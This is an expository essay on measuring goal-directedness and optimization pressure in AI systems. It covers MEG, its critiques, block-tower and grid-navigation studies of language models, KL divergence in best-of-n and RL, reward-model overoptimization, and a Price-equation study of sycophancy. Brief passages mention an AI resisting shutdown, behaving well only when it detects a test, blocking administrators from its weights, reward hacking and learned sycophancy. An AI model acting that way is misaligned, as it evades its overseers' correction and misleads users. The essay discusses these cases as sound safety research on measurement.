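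*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns this idea into a calculation. It compares two explanations of a system's behaviour, that the system is a device, which responds to its inputs by some rule, or that it is an agent, which mostly takes the best available step towards a goal. It gives each explanation a prior probability of one half, then uses Bayes' rule to update on what the system did.

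"Agents and Devices" tests its method on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The device explanation is that the triangle chooses each move from its previous move and whatever is in front of it, while the agent explanation is that it is heading for one of the balloons. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds favoured the device explanation by more than 200 million to one. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, they favoured the agent explanation by about 940 to one. They favoured the agent explanation even more strongly, by about 100,000 to one, when the triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon instead of the 36 it needed. The blue balloon was hard to reach, so even an inefficient route to it was good evidence of agency.

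Orseau and his coauthors steered the triangle themselves, so they already knew the answers. Their results also depended on how they defined an agent. One triangle headed towards the magenta balloon, then turned towards the green one. It looked like a device rather than an agent until they allowed agents to change goals.

### How MEG works

Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) is a graded version of Dennett's idea. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) calls a system goal-directed towards a utility function to the extent that you can predict its decisions by assuming it optimizes that function.

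To make such a prediction, you have to know how an imperfect optimizer would behave. MacDermott and colleagues construct a family of imaginary agents, one for each level of expected utility that is possible. Each is as random as it can be while still reaching its level, which avoids unnecessary assumptions about how an agent makes mistakes. When there is only one decision to make, they all follow the same formula:

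probability of option a = exp(β × utility of a) / Σ exp(β × utility of each option)

The number β sets how strongly an imaginary agent favours better options. At β = 0 the agent chooses at random, and as β grows it comes closer to always choosing the best option. You look for the imaginary agent that best predicts the real one, which is the one that gives the highest average log probability to the real agent's choices. From that average, you subtract the average log probability that random choice would give the same choices.

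In the paper's example, a mouse sees whether cheese is to its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. Finding the cheese has a utility of 1 and missing it has a utility of −1. The best predictor also gives the cheese's side a probability of 80%, which requires a β of about 0.69. Its average log probability is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or −0.50. For random choice, the figure is ln 0.5, or −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19 nats, or 0.28 bits. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69 nats, or 1 bit.

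You can read the score as evidence for the goal over random choice. At 0.28 bits a run, 24 runs would typically favour the cheese hypothesis by about 100 to one.

Garrabrant's measure gives the same two figures if you reverse the direction of its KL divergence. The figures match because, under the formula, the log probability of an option is β times its utility, minus a constant. The average log probability therefore depends on the real agent's choices only through its expected utility, and the best β gives the imaginary agent the same expected utility as the real one. So for a known utility function, MEG is the smallest departure from random choice that achieves the real agent's expected utility.

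For example, suppose an agent can choose any of the three outcomes worth 0, 3 and 4, and always takes the middle one. Its behavior is perfectly predictable, but the imaginary agent with an expected utility of 3 takes the middle outcome only 36% of the time. The real agent therefore scores 0.12 bits, the same as an agent that takes the best outcome three quarters of the time and the worst one otherwise.

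If you don't know the agent's goal, you can try a class of utility functions and keep the highest score. For the agent that always takes the middle outcome, a utility function that ranks that outcome first predicts every choice, and the score rises to log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits.

Changing the zero or the unit of the utility function doesn't affect the score, because β adjusts to the change. The score also doesn't distinguish pursuing a goal from avoiding it, so a mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 1 bit too. MacDermott and colleagues mention that you could make the score negative for agents that do worse than random.

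For an agent that makes many moves, the algorithm works backwards from the last one. It gives each move a value that includes how well an equally imperfect agent would do afterwards, and the imaginary agent acts according to these values. The algorithm raises β if the imaginary agent gets less utility than the real one and lowers β if the imaginary agent gets more, repeating this until their utilities match. When the goal is unknown, the algorithm adjusts the utility function at the same time.

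### Walking along a cliff

MacDermott and colleagues tried the algorithm in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right, with a cliff along the top row between them. It loses 10 points on a cliff square and 1 point on an ordinary one, and it gains 10 at the goal. The wind pushes it one extra square up 30% of the time.

In their first experiment, MacDermott and colleagues took the best possible strategy and replaced some of its moves with random ones. As the share of random moves rose from 10% to 40% and then 80%, the goal-directedness score for the real reward fell from 2.4 nats to 0.5 and then to almost zero. They also looked for the best-fitting goal, using a small neural network as the utility function, and the score for that goal fell from 26.1 to 6.2 and then 0.1.

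In the second experiment, the agents always played optimally but the goal got easier, growing from one square to four. The score for the real reward fell from 37.8 to 21.4 and then 16.8, before rising slightly to 18.9. The score for the best-fitting goal stayed between 32 and 36.

An easier goal lowers the score because more strategies achieve it, so achieving it is weaker evidence that the agent was trying. Suppose there is cheese behind one of four doors. A mouse that always finds it scores 2 bits. If there is cheese behind two of the doors, the mouse scores only 1 bit, because a mouse that chose randomly between those two would do equally well. But if the mouse always picks the same one of the two, the narrower goal of reaching that door still scores 2 bits. The agents in CliffWorld behaved like this mouse, heading for the nearest goal squares even when other squares would also have counted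 as goals.

Two of the figures are somewhat suspicious. With a single goal square, the best-fitting goal scored 34.3 and the real reward scored 37.8. If the neural network can represent the real reward, the best fit should score at least as high. MacDermott and colleagues warn that training may not find the best utility function, so the algorithm only gives a lower bound.

The score also falls surprisingly far when an agent makes a few mistakes. The optimal agents scored at least 16.8, but an agent that moved randomly 10% of the time scored 2.4, even though it still usually made the right move. This is probably because of the cliff. The score for a known reward depends only on the total points an agent earns, and a few random steps beside the cliff lost so many points that a much more random agent could have earned the same total.

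MacDermott and colleagues built all these agents and knew what they were for. Like the triangle, the agents show that the formula behaves roughly as intended, but nobody learned anything new about a system from them.

### Intermediate goals

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* also proves that if an agent's decisions can affect a final target only through certain intermediate variables, the agent's MEG towards those variables is at least as high as its MEG towards the target. This result applies when any utility function over either set of variables is allowed.

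The proof assigns each intermediate state a utility equal to the expected utility of what follows. Suppose a mouse has a 90% chance of finding cheese worth 1 in an open box and no chance of getting it from a shut one. An open box is then worth 0.9 and a shut box 0. Any strategy has the same expected utility whether you count cheese or open boxes, so every model that predicts the mouse's behavior by assuming it cares about cheese has an equivalent that assumes it cares about open boxes. A different utility function for boxes may predict the behavior even better.

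This helps anyone who can't wait for a long plan to finish, because an agent with a goal for next week must also look goal-directed about tomorrow's state. But it means MEG can't distinguish means from ends. An AI that avoids shutdown to complete a task could get the same score for staying on as one that values staying on for its own sake.

### What MEG needs to know

The algorithm needs access to the agent's environment, because it has to evaluate how well other strategies would have done there. A developer with a million transcripts of an assistant knows what the assistant did, but not how its users would have responded if it had behaved differently.

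MacDermott and colleagues also accept that the calculation may be intractable in large settings. *rePIRL* (2026), which tries to learn reward functions for language models from examples of good reasoning, rejects the traditional version of a closely related method because it requires a sum over every possible state and action. If a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words and fragments of words), there are 10⁵⁰ possible replies of ten tokens.

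You also have to choose the right variables. If you allow any utility function over an agent's own actions, every deterministic agent gets the highest possible score, because some utility function ranks exactly those actions first. A language model that always gives the same reply to a prompt would score 16.6 bits per token, whether the reply was an escape plan or a recipe. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think you would learn little from measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes. Leaving out variables the agent cares about can also mislead you, by making the score too low.

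The score also depends on the situations in which you observed the agent. Two almost identical strategies can get very different scores if they differ in their first move, because they may then end up in different situations. If a model behaves well only when it detects a test, MEG computed on the test reflects only the good behaviour.

### No cheese, a black hole and two mice

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (August 2025), Rajcic and Søgaard argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. MEG is one of the main measures they criticize, and they use its mouse example to construct difficult cases for it.

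In one example, there is no cheese for the mouse to find. Every strategy is then equally good, so a mouse that wanders at random is behaving optimally. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that the definition is too permissive, because it counts any agent as goal-directed towards anything it can't influence.

The formula gives the opposite answer. MacDermott and colleagues proved that a system scores zero for any goal it can't affect. If every strategy has the same expected utility, there is only one level of success, and the most random way to reach it is to choose uniformly at random. The only imaginary agent in the family is then the random one, and subtracting its score from itself leaves zero. Rajcic and Søgaard concede this in a footnote, but reply that zero is also the highest score available, so all behaviours are "equally goal-directed" towards the missing cheese. But a score of zero means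 that none of these behaviours is goal-directed towards the cheese.

The same result implies that a stone scores zero if it can't move, even if it craves cheese, as Rajcic and Søgaard accept it may. The stone has only one option at each step, and the logarithm of 1 is 0. Filan's bottle cap would score zero for the same reason.

In another example, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. Its score for falling into the hole is still zero, because MacDermott and colleagues' proof works whenever every strategy has the same expected utility. They state the result only for cases where decisions have no causal path to the utility, and Rajcic and Søgaard aren't sure it applies here, because the mouse's choice affects its route. A mouse that always goes left can score 1 bit for the separate goal of going left.

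The example with two mice poses a more serious problem. Both want the cheese, and each decides where to go while watching the other. An arrow runs from each mouse's decision to the other's, forming a loop, which the kind of causal diagram that MEG uses can't contain. Game theory offers ways to handle this, but Rajcic and Søgaard point out that the computation required grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

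You can remove the loop by dividing time into steps, so that each mouse reacts to the other's last move. If the second mouse has fixed habits, you can then treat it as part of the environment and compute MEG for the first. The method fails when the second mouse adapts, because working out how well other strategies would have done requires knowing how it would have responded to each one, including whether it would have seen through a bluff. The same problem usually arises when an AI system deals with people or other AI systems.

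Rajcic and Søgaard also ask which goal a score is about. A mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. If these goals always coincide in the experiment, they predict the same moves and get the same score. You can separate some of them by changing the experiment, such as by swapping the cheese for another food, but there will always be finer distinctions you haven't tested.

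MacDermott and colleagues could accept most of this. They describe MEG as the evidence that a chosen set of variables provides about an agent, and they took from Dennett the idea that to have a goal is to be usefully predictable. Rajcic and Søgaard are open to treating such measures as practical tools in suitable settings. The no-cheese and black-hole examples don't count against MEG, but the other two are good reasons not to expect a single number for how goal-directed an AI system is in general.

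### Abilities that a model doesn't use

Tom Everitt, who helped develop MEG, later worked on a measure meant to separate an agent's goal-directedness from its ability. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) objects that earlier measures, including MEG, don't do this. A weak chess player who concentrates on every move may be trying harder than a distracted grandmaster. The objection is correct, since MEG with a known goal depends only on how well the agent does.

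Everitt and colleagues therefore compare a model's performance with what it could have achieved by making full use of its abilities:

goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (score at full ability − random score)

A score of 1 means that the model made full use of its abilities, and 0 means that it did no better than chance. Suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of three blocks, which are 6, 8 and 10 cm high. A random pair averages 16 cm, and the best pair makes 18 cm. If the model's skill at measuring blocks should get it to 17.8 cm on average, but it averages only 17.1 cm, its goal-directedness is 1.1/1.8, or 0.61. It would score 1 if it averaged 17.8 cm, even though it would sometimes choose the wrong pair.

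The hard part is finding out what a model could have done. Everitt and colleagues split each task into parts and tested the model on each part separately. In the tower task, the model can measure a block as often as it likes, but each reading has a random error of about 10%. The researchers first asked the model to estimate the height of a single block and recorded its errors. Then they simulated 10,000 attempts by a builder who makes errors of that size and always picks the two blocks that seem tallest.

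In the spring of 2025, they tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic on tasks with three to five blocks. One task was to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In another, the model also had to build the towers, while one action in five went wrong at random and Wikipedia passages sometimes interrupted it. A combined version also hid the blocks' heights.

Most models didn't make full use of their abilities, even on these small tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements when estimating heights was only the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably take several measurements, but didn't. Telling models to "really go for it" helped a little, but they still didn't use their abilities fully.

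The measure also showed something that the raw results did not. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building a given set of towers when that was their only task, but they did no better than the other models when they also had to plan the towers. From the results on the larger task alone, you might have concluded that they couldn't build towers.

This comes closer to passing the third test than any MEG result, because these were real models and nobody had built the answer into them. Everitt and colleagues also checked the results by counting how many measurements each model took on the single-block task and by watching whether a model would rebuild a tower that kept falling down. Both checks ranked the models in roughly the same order as the formula, although some of the Gemini models were out of place.

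The measure assumes that a model uses its full ability on the small tasks. If it underperforms there too, the estimate of its ability will be too low, and it may look perfectly goal-directed. Everitt and colleagues also measured only how well the models pursued the goal in the prompt. Developers may have trained a model to keep its answers short, in which case skipping measurements could serve that goal. The study also excluded reasoning models because they kept making up the environment's responses instead of waiting for them, so its results don't cover the kind of model that has since become standard.

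The counterfactual check shows that researchers could have found some of this without the formula. Counting measurements shows that the models took too few, and comparing GPT-4o's performance on part of the task with its performance on the whole task shows that it could build better than it did. The formula puts these comparisons on one scale, so that researchers can compare models with different abilities. It does not compute MEG, because it does not predict a model's individual choices and uses only the model's scores and a good estimate of what the model can do.

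### The useless key

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026, ICML) used a setting closer to MEG's own. It tested how GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open model from OpenAI, found its way across a grid. The model received the whole grid as text and chose one move at a time. The grids were 7 to 15 squares wide and ranged from open floors to mazes.

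The model made optimal moves 97% of the time on the smallest grids and 79% of the time on the largest. Rotating or reflecting a grid, which changes how it looks but not how hard it is, made no significant difference.

Arghal and colleagues then added a key. When the model needed the key to open a locked door blocking its way, it fetched the key in every run. When they removed the door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its moves off the shortest route went towards the key. On grids with two equally short routes, one passing a useless key, the model collected the key 67% of the time. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from games that keys are worth having.

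The 17% is hard to interpret without a baseline. An agent that ignored the key would also step on it occasionally, at a rate that depends on where the key lies. The 67% is easier to interpret because the natural comparison for two equal routes is 50%.

For their main results, Arghal and colleagues computed the share of optimal moves, the randomness of the model's choices, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence (a symmetric variant of KL divergence) between its behaviour and the optimal strategy. These measures differ from MEG because they compare the model with one perfect walker, while MEG compares it with a range of imperfect ones and subtracts the score of random choice.

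They knew about MEG but doubted that behaviour alone can show what an agent is pursuing. A model that goes the wrong way might be indifferent to the goal or mistaken about where it is. So they trained small classifiers, called probes, to reconstruct a map of the grid from the model's internal activity. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed map. The maps were imprecise, and the moves fitted the real grid better overall, so this is only moderate evidence that the model was acting on false beliefs. But MEG computed on the real grid would count every such mistake as a lack of goal-directedness.

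MEG might not have added much in any case. Suppose, for simplicity, that every square has one right move out of four and that mistakes are spread evenly over the other three. The model's 97% accuracy on the smallest grids then comes to about 1.8 bits a move, and its 79% on the largest to about 0.9 bits. These figures fall as the grids get harder, just as the percentages do, and add no information.

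### A near relative of MEG

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) seems to come closest to running MEG on a language model. They used the same small model and a single 9-by-9 grid with a key and a locked door. They applied inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a goal from behaviour. This method assigns a value to each state and assumes that the model favours moves to states with higher values, following the same exponential formula as MEG.

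Okcu and colleagues fitted these values to some of the model's moves and then used them to predict the others. They predicted 29% of its moves correctly when they forced the model to answer without reasoning, and 45% when it reasoned first. Guessing at random among the four directions would be right 25% of the time.

Unlike MEG, their calculation looks only one move ahead and builds the values from the model's own internal activity. They also reported the share of moves it predicted, whereas MEG would use log probabilities and subtract those of random choice.

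The plain description "it takes the shortest route to the key, then the door, then the goal" would probably have predicted the model's moves much better than the fitted values did. Arghal and colleagues found that about 99% of this model's moves were optimal on similar grids with a key and a door. Some squares have more than one best move, and the two studies used different grids, but these factors are unlikely to explain the whole gap in accuracy.

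Okcu and colleagues also estimated where the model believed it was, worked out the best move given that belief, and used the values to calculate the loss from the model's actual move. Reasoning reduced the average loss from 0.47 to 0.27. In three cases, the model walked into a wall but correctly reported that the way was blocked when they asked it separately. Like Everitt and colleagues' results with the blocks, this suggests that a model can have what it needs to choose well and still not use it.

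### Frontier models

Nobody appears to have published a MEG score for a frontier model. *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists MEG among approaches that help AI systems keep to their goals, but MEG can only measure a system, not help it do this. Xu and Rivera had earlier said in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* that the most rigorous definitions are difficult to compute in practice.

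Other researchers have computed related quantities for language models. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) infers a utility function from a model's decisions under uncertainty. This also requires knowing what the model believes, because different combinations of beliefs and goals can lead to the same choice. For example, a model that recommends an operation may think the disease is likely, or it may think the disease is unlikely but terrible to miss. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) estimates how much influence an agent has over its environment. Like Turner's power, empowerment measures what an agent could bring about, not whether it is trying to do so.

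Nobody has calculated MEG for the grid experiments, but doing so would take little computing power. A 15 by 15 grid has at most 225 positions, and MacDermott and colleagues ran their own experiments on a laptop. MEG would also be easy to calculate for a frontier model if the choice were simple enough. Rajcic and Søgaard give the example of a language model that might block administrators' access to its own weights. If a model in a test can either block or allow access, and blocks it in 80% of runs, it scores 0.28 bits, the same as the mouse. But anyone worried about the model would already have learned what they needed from the 80% figure.

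The score would be more useful for an agent that spends days on a server, where no single percentage describes what it does. But to compute it, a researcher would have to decide which of the server's thousands of variables might matter to the agent, then find out what a range of other strategies would have achieved. MacDermott and colleagues left larger experiments on real-world data to future work, and two years later the only published MEG scores seem to be for small simulated worlds.

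## Measures used on language models during training

Measuring how strongly training has optimized a language model is easier than computing its MEG score, because the default distribution is the starting model, which a developer can still sample from as often as they like.

Both models assign a probability to any answer, so the developer can estimate the KL divergence between them from a sample of the trained model's answers. The harder part of the third test is whether the developer can learn anything from the estimate.

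### Keeping the best of n answers

The simplest way to optimize a model's answers without changing the model is best-of-n selection. You draw n answers to a prompt and keep the one the proxy scores highest.

To work out the KL divergence, give each answer a rank u, the share of the starting model's probability that lies on lower-scoring answers. An answer with a u of 0.9 beats 90% of what the model would write. If no two answers tie, the rank of a random answer is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n answers ranks below u only if all n do, which has a probability of uⁿ. Differentiating this shows that selection makes an answer of rank u more likely by a factor of n × uⁿ⁻¹. KL divergence is the average logarithm of that factor, or ln n plus (n − 1) times the average of ln u. For the best of n answers, the average of ln u is −1/n, so

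KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

With 16 answers, this is 2.773 − 0.9375, or about 1.84 nats (2.65 bits).

The 2008 measure gives a different figure. An answer of rank u scores −ln(1 − u) nats, because 1 − u is the default probability of doing at least as well. For random answers, these scores have the same distribution as the lifetimes of light bulbs that are equally likely to fail at any moment and last one year on average. The best of 16 answers corresponds to the last of 16 bulbs to fail. With 16 bulbs burning, the first failure comes after 1/16 of a year on average, the next after another 1/15, and so on until the last bulb, which burns alone for a further year. The expected score is therefore

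1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/16 = 3.38 nats, or 4.88 bits

Most of the gap between the two figures exists even without selection. A single random answer has a KL divergence of 0 but averages 1 nat on the 2008 measure, just as the random mouse scored above zero.

Neither figure depends on how good the proxy is. If the proxy were a random number generator, best-of-16 would still score 2.65 bits on one measure and 4.88 on the other, but the answers would be no better than without selection.

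The KL formula for best-of-n sampling is exact only when there are no ties. Suppose the proxy marks answers right or wrong, the model is right half the time, and ties are broken at random. The best of 16 answers is right unless all 16 are wrong, which happens once in 65,536 tries. Selection therefore roughly doubles the probability of each right answer, so the KL divergence is almost exactly 1 bit, while the formula gives 2.65. Drawing 1,000 answers would leave the divergence at 1 bit, but the formula would give 8.5.

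With ties, the formula is an upper bound. If we attach a random number to each answer to break ties, no two pairs of answer and number tie, so the formula is exact for the pairs. Ignoring the numbers cannot increase the KL divergence, because it can only remove differences between the two distributions. A language model has a finite number of possible answers of a given length and can write the same one twice, so the formula is strictly always a bound. It is very close when the answers are long and the proxy scores them finely.

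### Gao's gold reward

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) introduced the founding study of KL divergence as a measure of optimization in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They wanted to know how far developers can optimize against a proxy before real quality starts to fall. Having people judge enough answers would have been too expensive, so they used a language model with 6 billion parameters as the judge and treated its scores, which they called the gold reward, as the truth.

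Gao and his coauthors used the gold model to compare 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict which answer in each pair the gold model scored higher. They optimized another model's answers against each proxy, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning. The gold score typically rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

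They fitted a curve to the gold score for each method. With d as the square root of the KL divergence in nats, the curves are

best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

The starting model's average score is zero. The coefficients α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the size of the proxy, among other things. Gao and colleagues noted that the curve for reinforcement learning can't be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.

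Made-up coefficients show how the curves behave. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, the best-of-n curve peaks at a gold score of 1 when d is 2, which is a KL divergence of 4 nats and takes about 147 answers. The score falls back to zero at 16 nats, which would take about 24 million answers. For reinforcement learning with α = 1 and β = 0.5, the curve peaks at a gold score of 1.36, at 7.4 nats.

The study's best-of-n curve also predicted results beyond the data used to choose it. The researchers chose the curve after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, or about 6 nats, and it still fitted when they ran the experiment with up to 60,000 answers, or about 10 nats. The coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the proxy, so the researchers could also predict how high the gold score would get with proxies of different sizes. They never found a satisfactory curve for the proxy score itself.

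This passes the third test. Gao and colleagues computed the measure for language models of the kind people used at the time, didn't know the answer beforehand, and confirmed it against a separate score. The main reservation is that the separate score came from another model instead of people.

The counterfactual check gives a mixed result for KL divergence. For best-of-n, KL divergence is a function of n, the number of answers, so you could write the same curve in terms of n. KL divergence makes the curve simpler but adds no information. For reinforcement learning, KL divergence does better than the plain alternative, the number of training steps. When Gao and colleagues varied the strength of the KL penalty, the same number of steps produced different KL divergences, but the gold score still depended only on the KL divergence reached.

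### Why 5 nats isn't always 5 nats

The same study showed that KL divergence can't be used to compare different optimization methods. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n to improve the gold score, and the score also started to fall at a much larger KL divergence. At 5 nats, for example, one method might be past its peak while the other is still improving. Best-of-n only chooses among answers the starting model already writes, and its KL divergence grows roughly with the logarithm of n. In reinforcement learning, each step builds on the last, and the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

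Gao and colleagues explained that a model can change in ways unrelated to the reward. Suppose a model opens half its answers with "Certainly" and half with "Of course", and training leaves it always using "Certainly". This change adds 1 bit of KL divergence per answer but achieves nothing. A targeted change can produce a much smaller KL divergence. If training makes a model reveal a password once in 1,000 conversations instead of once in a million, the divergence is less than 0.01 bits.

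In the right-or-wrong example, a model that starts out right half the time on a question can become always right by moving 1 bit. If training moves its answers to that question by 20 bits, the other 19 went into changes that accuracy didn't require, such as a new style or longer explanations. Counting only the 1 bit is close to Garrabrant's idea of measuring the smallest disturbance that would have done as well.

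The proxy score was a better common scale. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning began with a larger gap between the scores and reached a higher peak. The best way they found to compare methods was therefore the simple alternative of measuring how far the score being optimized had risen.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" tries to explain why the gold score falls. The simplest theory is that the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise. If the reward and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance, then on average half of any gain in the proxy score is a gain in the gold score. Under this theory the gold score should never fall as the proxy score rises. It did fall, so the proxy's errors must have been more harmful than this theory assumes.

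### The penalty

Developers originally added the KL penalty to stop a model from exploiting a faulty reward. It didn't help with this in Gao and colleagues' experiments. At a given KL divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score but not the gold score. It affected the gold score much as stopping the training early would. Gao and colleagues warned that this result might be sensitive to their settings, and they left the penalty out of all their other experiments.

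A more basic weakness of KL divergence as a safeguard is that a model can exploit rare, enormous errors in its reward while staying very close to the original model by this measure, as Kwa and colleagues proved. Other divergences, such as chi-squared, don't allow this. Let w be the factor by which training changes an answer's probability. KL divergence is the average of log w under the new model. Chi-squared divergence is the variance of w under the original model, so it grows very quickly when a rare answer becomes much more common.

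In the heavy-tailed example, two policies each raised the expected proxy score by about 15. The one that relied on rarer, larger errors had a lower KL divergence but a higher chi-squared divergence, about 100 million compared with 100,000 for the other policy.

Chi-squared divergence also limits how far any change to the model can move a quantity's average. The limit is the quantity's standard deviation under the starting model multiplied by the square root of the divergence. The error in this example has a standard deviation of 0.87, so adding 15 to its average requires a chi-squared divergence of at least 300. The limit disappears if the tail is so heavy that the standard deviation is infinite.

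*Correlated Proxies* (Cassidy Laidlaw, Shivam Singhal and Anca Dragan, 2025) turns this limit into a guarantee about real value. If the proxy has a correlation of 0.8 with real value under the starting model, then, measured in standard deviations, the proxy equals 0.8 times real value plus 0.6 times something uncorrelated with real value. The limit applies to the uncorrelated part, so any gain in the proxy beyond 0.6 times the square root of the divergence must come from an increase in real value.

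For best-of-n without ties, the chi-squared divergence is n²/(2n − 1) − 1, or 7.26 for 16 answers. If proxy scores are normally distributed, the best of 16 is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. When the proxy has a correlation of 0.8 with real value, the part of the proxy uncorrelated with real value can account for at most 1.62 of that, so real value must rise by at least 0.19 standard deviations to supply the remaining 0.15. With 32 answers the proxy gains 2.07, but the uncorrelated part could account for up to 2.34, so real value is no longer guaranteed to rise. The guarantee for 16 answers is conservative, since the real gain would be about 1.4 if real value and the proxy were jointly normal. Still, no limit on KL divergence can guarantee a gain when errors are heavy-tailed. Laidlaw and his coauthors also found that a chi-squared penalty prevented reward hacking better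 than a KL penalty in four realistic settings, including training a language model on human preferences.

Many developers have dropped the KL penalty or changed its purpose. ByteDance and Tsinghua University left it out of DAPO, their 2025 training recipe for reasoning models, because a model learning to reason at length is supposed to move far from where it started. The Allen Institute for AI also left it out when training Olmo 3, an open model. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, also from 2025, gives another reason to drop the penalty. It makes sense to keep a model near the answers a learned proxy was trained on, because the proxy is reliable only for answers like those, but a program that checks whether a mathematical answer is right doesn't have this limit.

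When training still includes the penalty, it often serves a different purpose. DeepSeek kept a small one when it trained R1-Zero, a forerunner of its R1 reasoning model, but replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps. The penalty then limits how fast the model changes, but not how far it ends up from where it started. Nvidia's ProRL, also from 2025, resets the reference in a similar way and uses the penalty to keep long runs stable. Practice can vary even within one paper, and Soubki and colleagues used no penalty in one of their two language-model experiments and a small one in the other.

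KL divergence can't be used to compare how much two training methods have optimized a model, but it may be more useful for predicting how much a model forgets. In *RL's Razor* (2025), Idan Shenfeld, Jyothish Pari and Pulkit Agrawal taught models new tasks and measured how much worse they became at old ones. The KL divergence from the starting model, measured on the new task, predicted this decline for both reinforcement learning and training on worked examples, so it could be used to compare how much the two methods harmed old abilities.

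### What an update selects for

A developer usually wants to know both how far the model has moved and what it has moved towards, including traits the reward doesn't target. Animal breeders have long had the same problem. From 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev bred foxes only for tameness, and within a few generations they also had floppy ears and curled tails. Soubki and colleagues use the term "hitchhiker" for a trait that spreads or shrinks in this way during training without being a target of the reward.

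Their tool is the Price equation, and it takes only a few lines to derive. Give each answer a score s for the trait, such as 1 if it flatters the user and 0 if it doesn't. An update multiplies the probability of each answer by its factor w. The new average of the trait is therefore the old model's average of w × s, and the change is

average of (w × s) − average of s

Probabilities still add up to 1 after the update, so the average of w is 1. You can multiply the second term by it without changing anything, which gives

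average of (w × s) − (average of w) × (average of s)

This is the covariance of w and s, called the selection term. If the trait score of a given answer can change, a second term, called the transmission term, is the average of w times that change. Whether a text is flattering doesn't depend on which version of the model wrote it, so the transmission term is zero for traits of the text.

For example, suppose a model answers questions that come with a suggested answer:

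| | Share before | Factor w | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the suggestion, right | 30% | 1.2 | 36% |
| Agrees with the suggestion, wrong | 20% | 0.8 | 16% |
| Disagrees, right | 20% | 1.2 | 24% |
| Disagrees, wrong | 30% | 0.8 | 24% |

The update favours right answers whether or not they agree with the suggestion. Agreement still rises from 50% to 52%, because answers that agree with the suggestion are more often right than those that don't. This rise of 2 percentage points equals the covariance of w and agreement, which is 0.02.

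The selection term is related to two other measures. If the trait is the reward itself, the selection term is the rise in expected reward, which is MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel's formula apart from the unit. Because chi-squared divergence is the variance of w, the limit it sets on any average also applies to the selection term. In the example, w has a standard deviation of 0.2 and agreement has one of 0.5, so no trait with the same standard deviation as agreement could have changed by more than 10 points.

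### The sycophancy experiment

Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, during the run of 100 updates on multiple-choice arithmetic. In five versions of the training, each question came with a hint, such as "My guess is B", which was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the version. A sixth version had no hints. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was right. They ran each version three times.

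The sycophancy measure used 512 other questions, each paired with two different wrong hints. The score is how much more often the model chose a particular wrong answer when the hint recommended it than when the hint recommended another. A model that ignores hints scores 0, even if it always picks the same letter, and one that always copies them scores 1.

When models were trained with hints that were right half the time, one of the three runs ended up following almost every wrong hint. With hints that were right 75% or 90% of the time, two of the three did. Wrong hints had almost no effect on models trained with less reliable hints or none. The models trained without hints got 99% of the questions right when they saw no hint. Copying a hint that is right 90% of the time is an easy way to earn most of the reward without learning arithmetic.

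The sum of the selection terms closely matched the measured change in sycophancy. Averaged over the three runs, the final difference between them was less than 0.016 in every version.

In a second experiment, Soubki and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-2B-Base on school mathematics problems for 20 updates. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of separate features, and tracked 15 of those features. Five were most active when the model was about to answer correctly, five when it was about to answer incorrectly, and five were unrelated to correctness.

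An internal feature can change its meaning during training, which would introduce the transmission term. The researchers avoided this by training only the layers after the one they measured, which kept the feature's activity fixed for any given text. They admitted that this may be impractical in realistic training. Predicted and measured changes from one update to the next had a correlation of 0.98. Features linked to right answers generally became more active, and those linked to wrong answers less active. Both levelled off after three to five updates, although the model's accuracy kept improving.

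These matches are less impressive than they look, because the Price equation is an identity and holds whatever training does. It would have matched just as well if the researchers had rewarded wrong answers or changed the parameters at random. Calculating w also requires the model from after the update, and anyone who has that model can measure the trait directly. The closeness of the match tests only whether the researchers sampled enough answers. In a simulation where they could calculate everything exactly, samples of fewer than 64 answers per update produced errors of up to 0.024, and larger samples reduced this to about 0.005.

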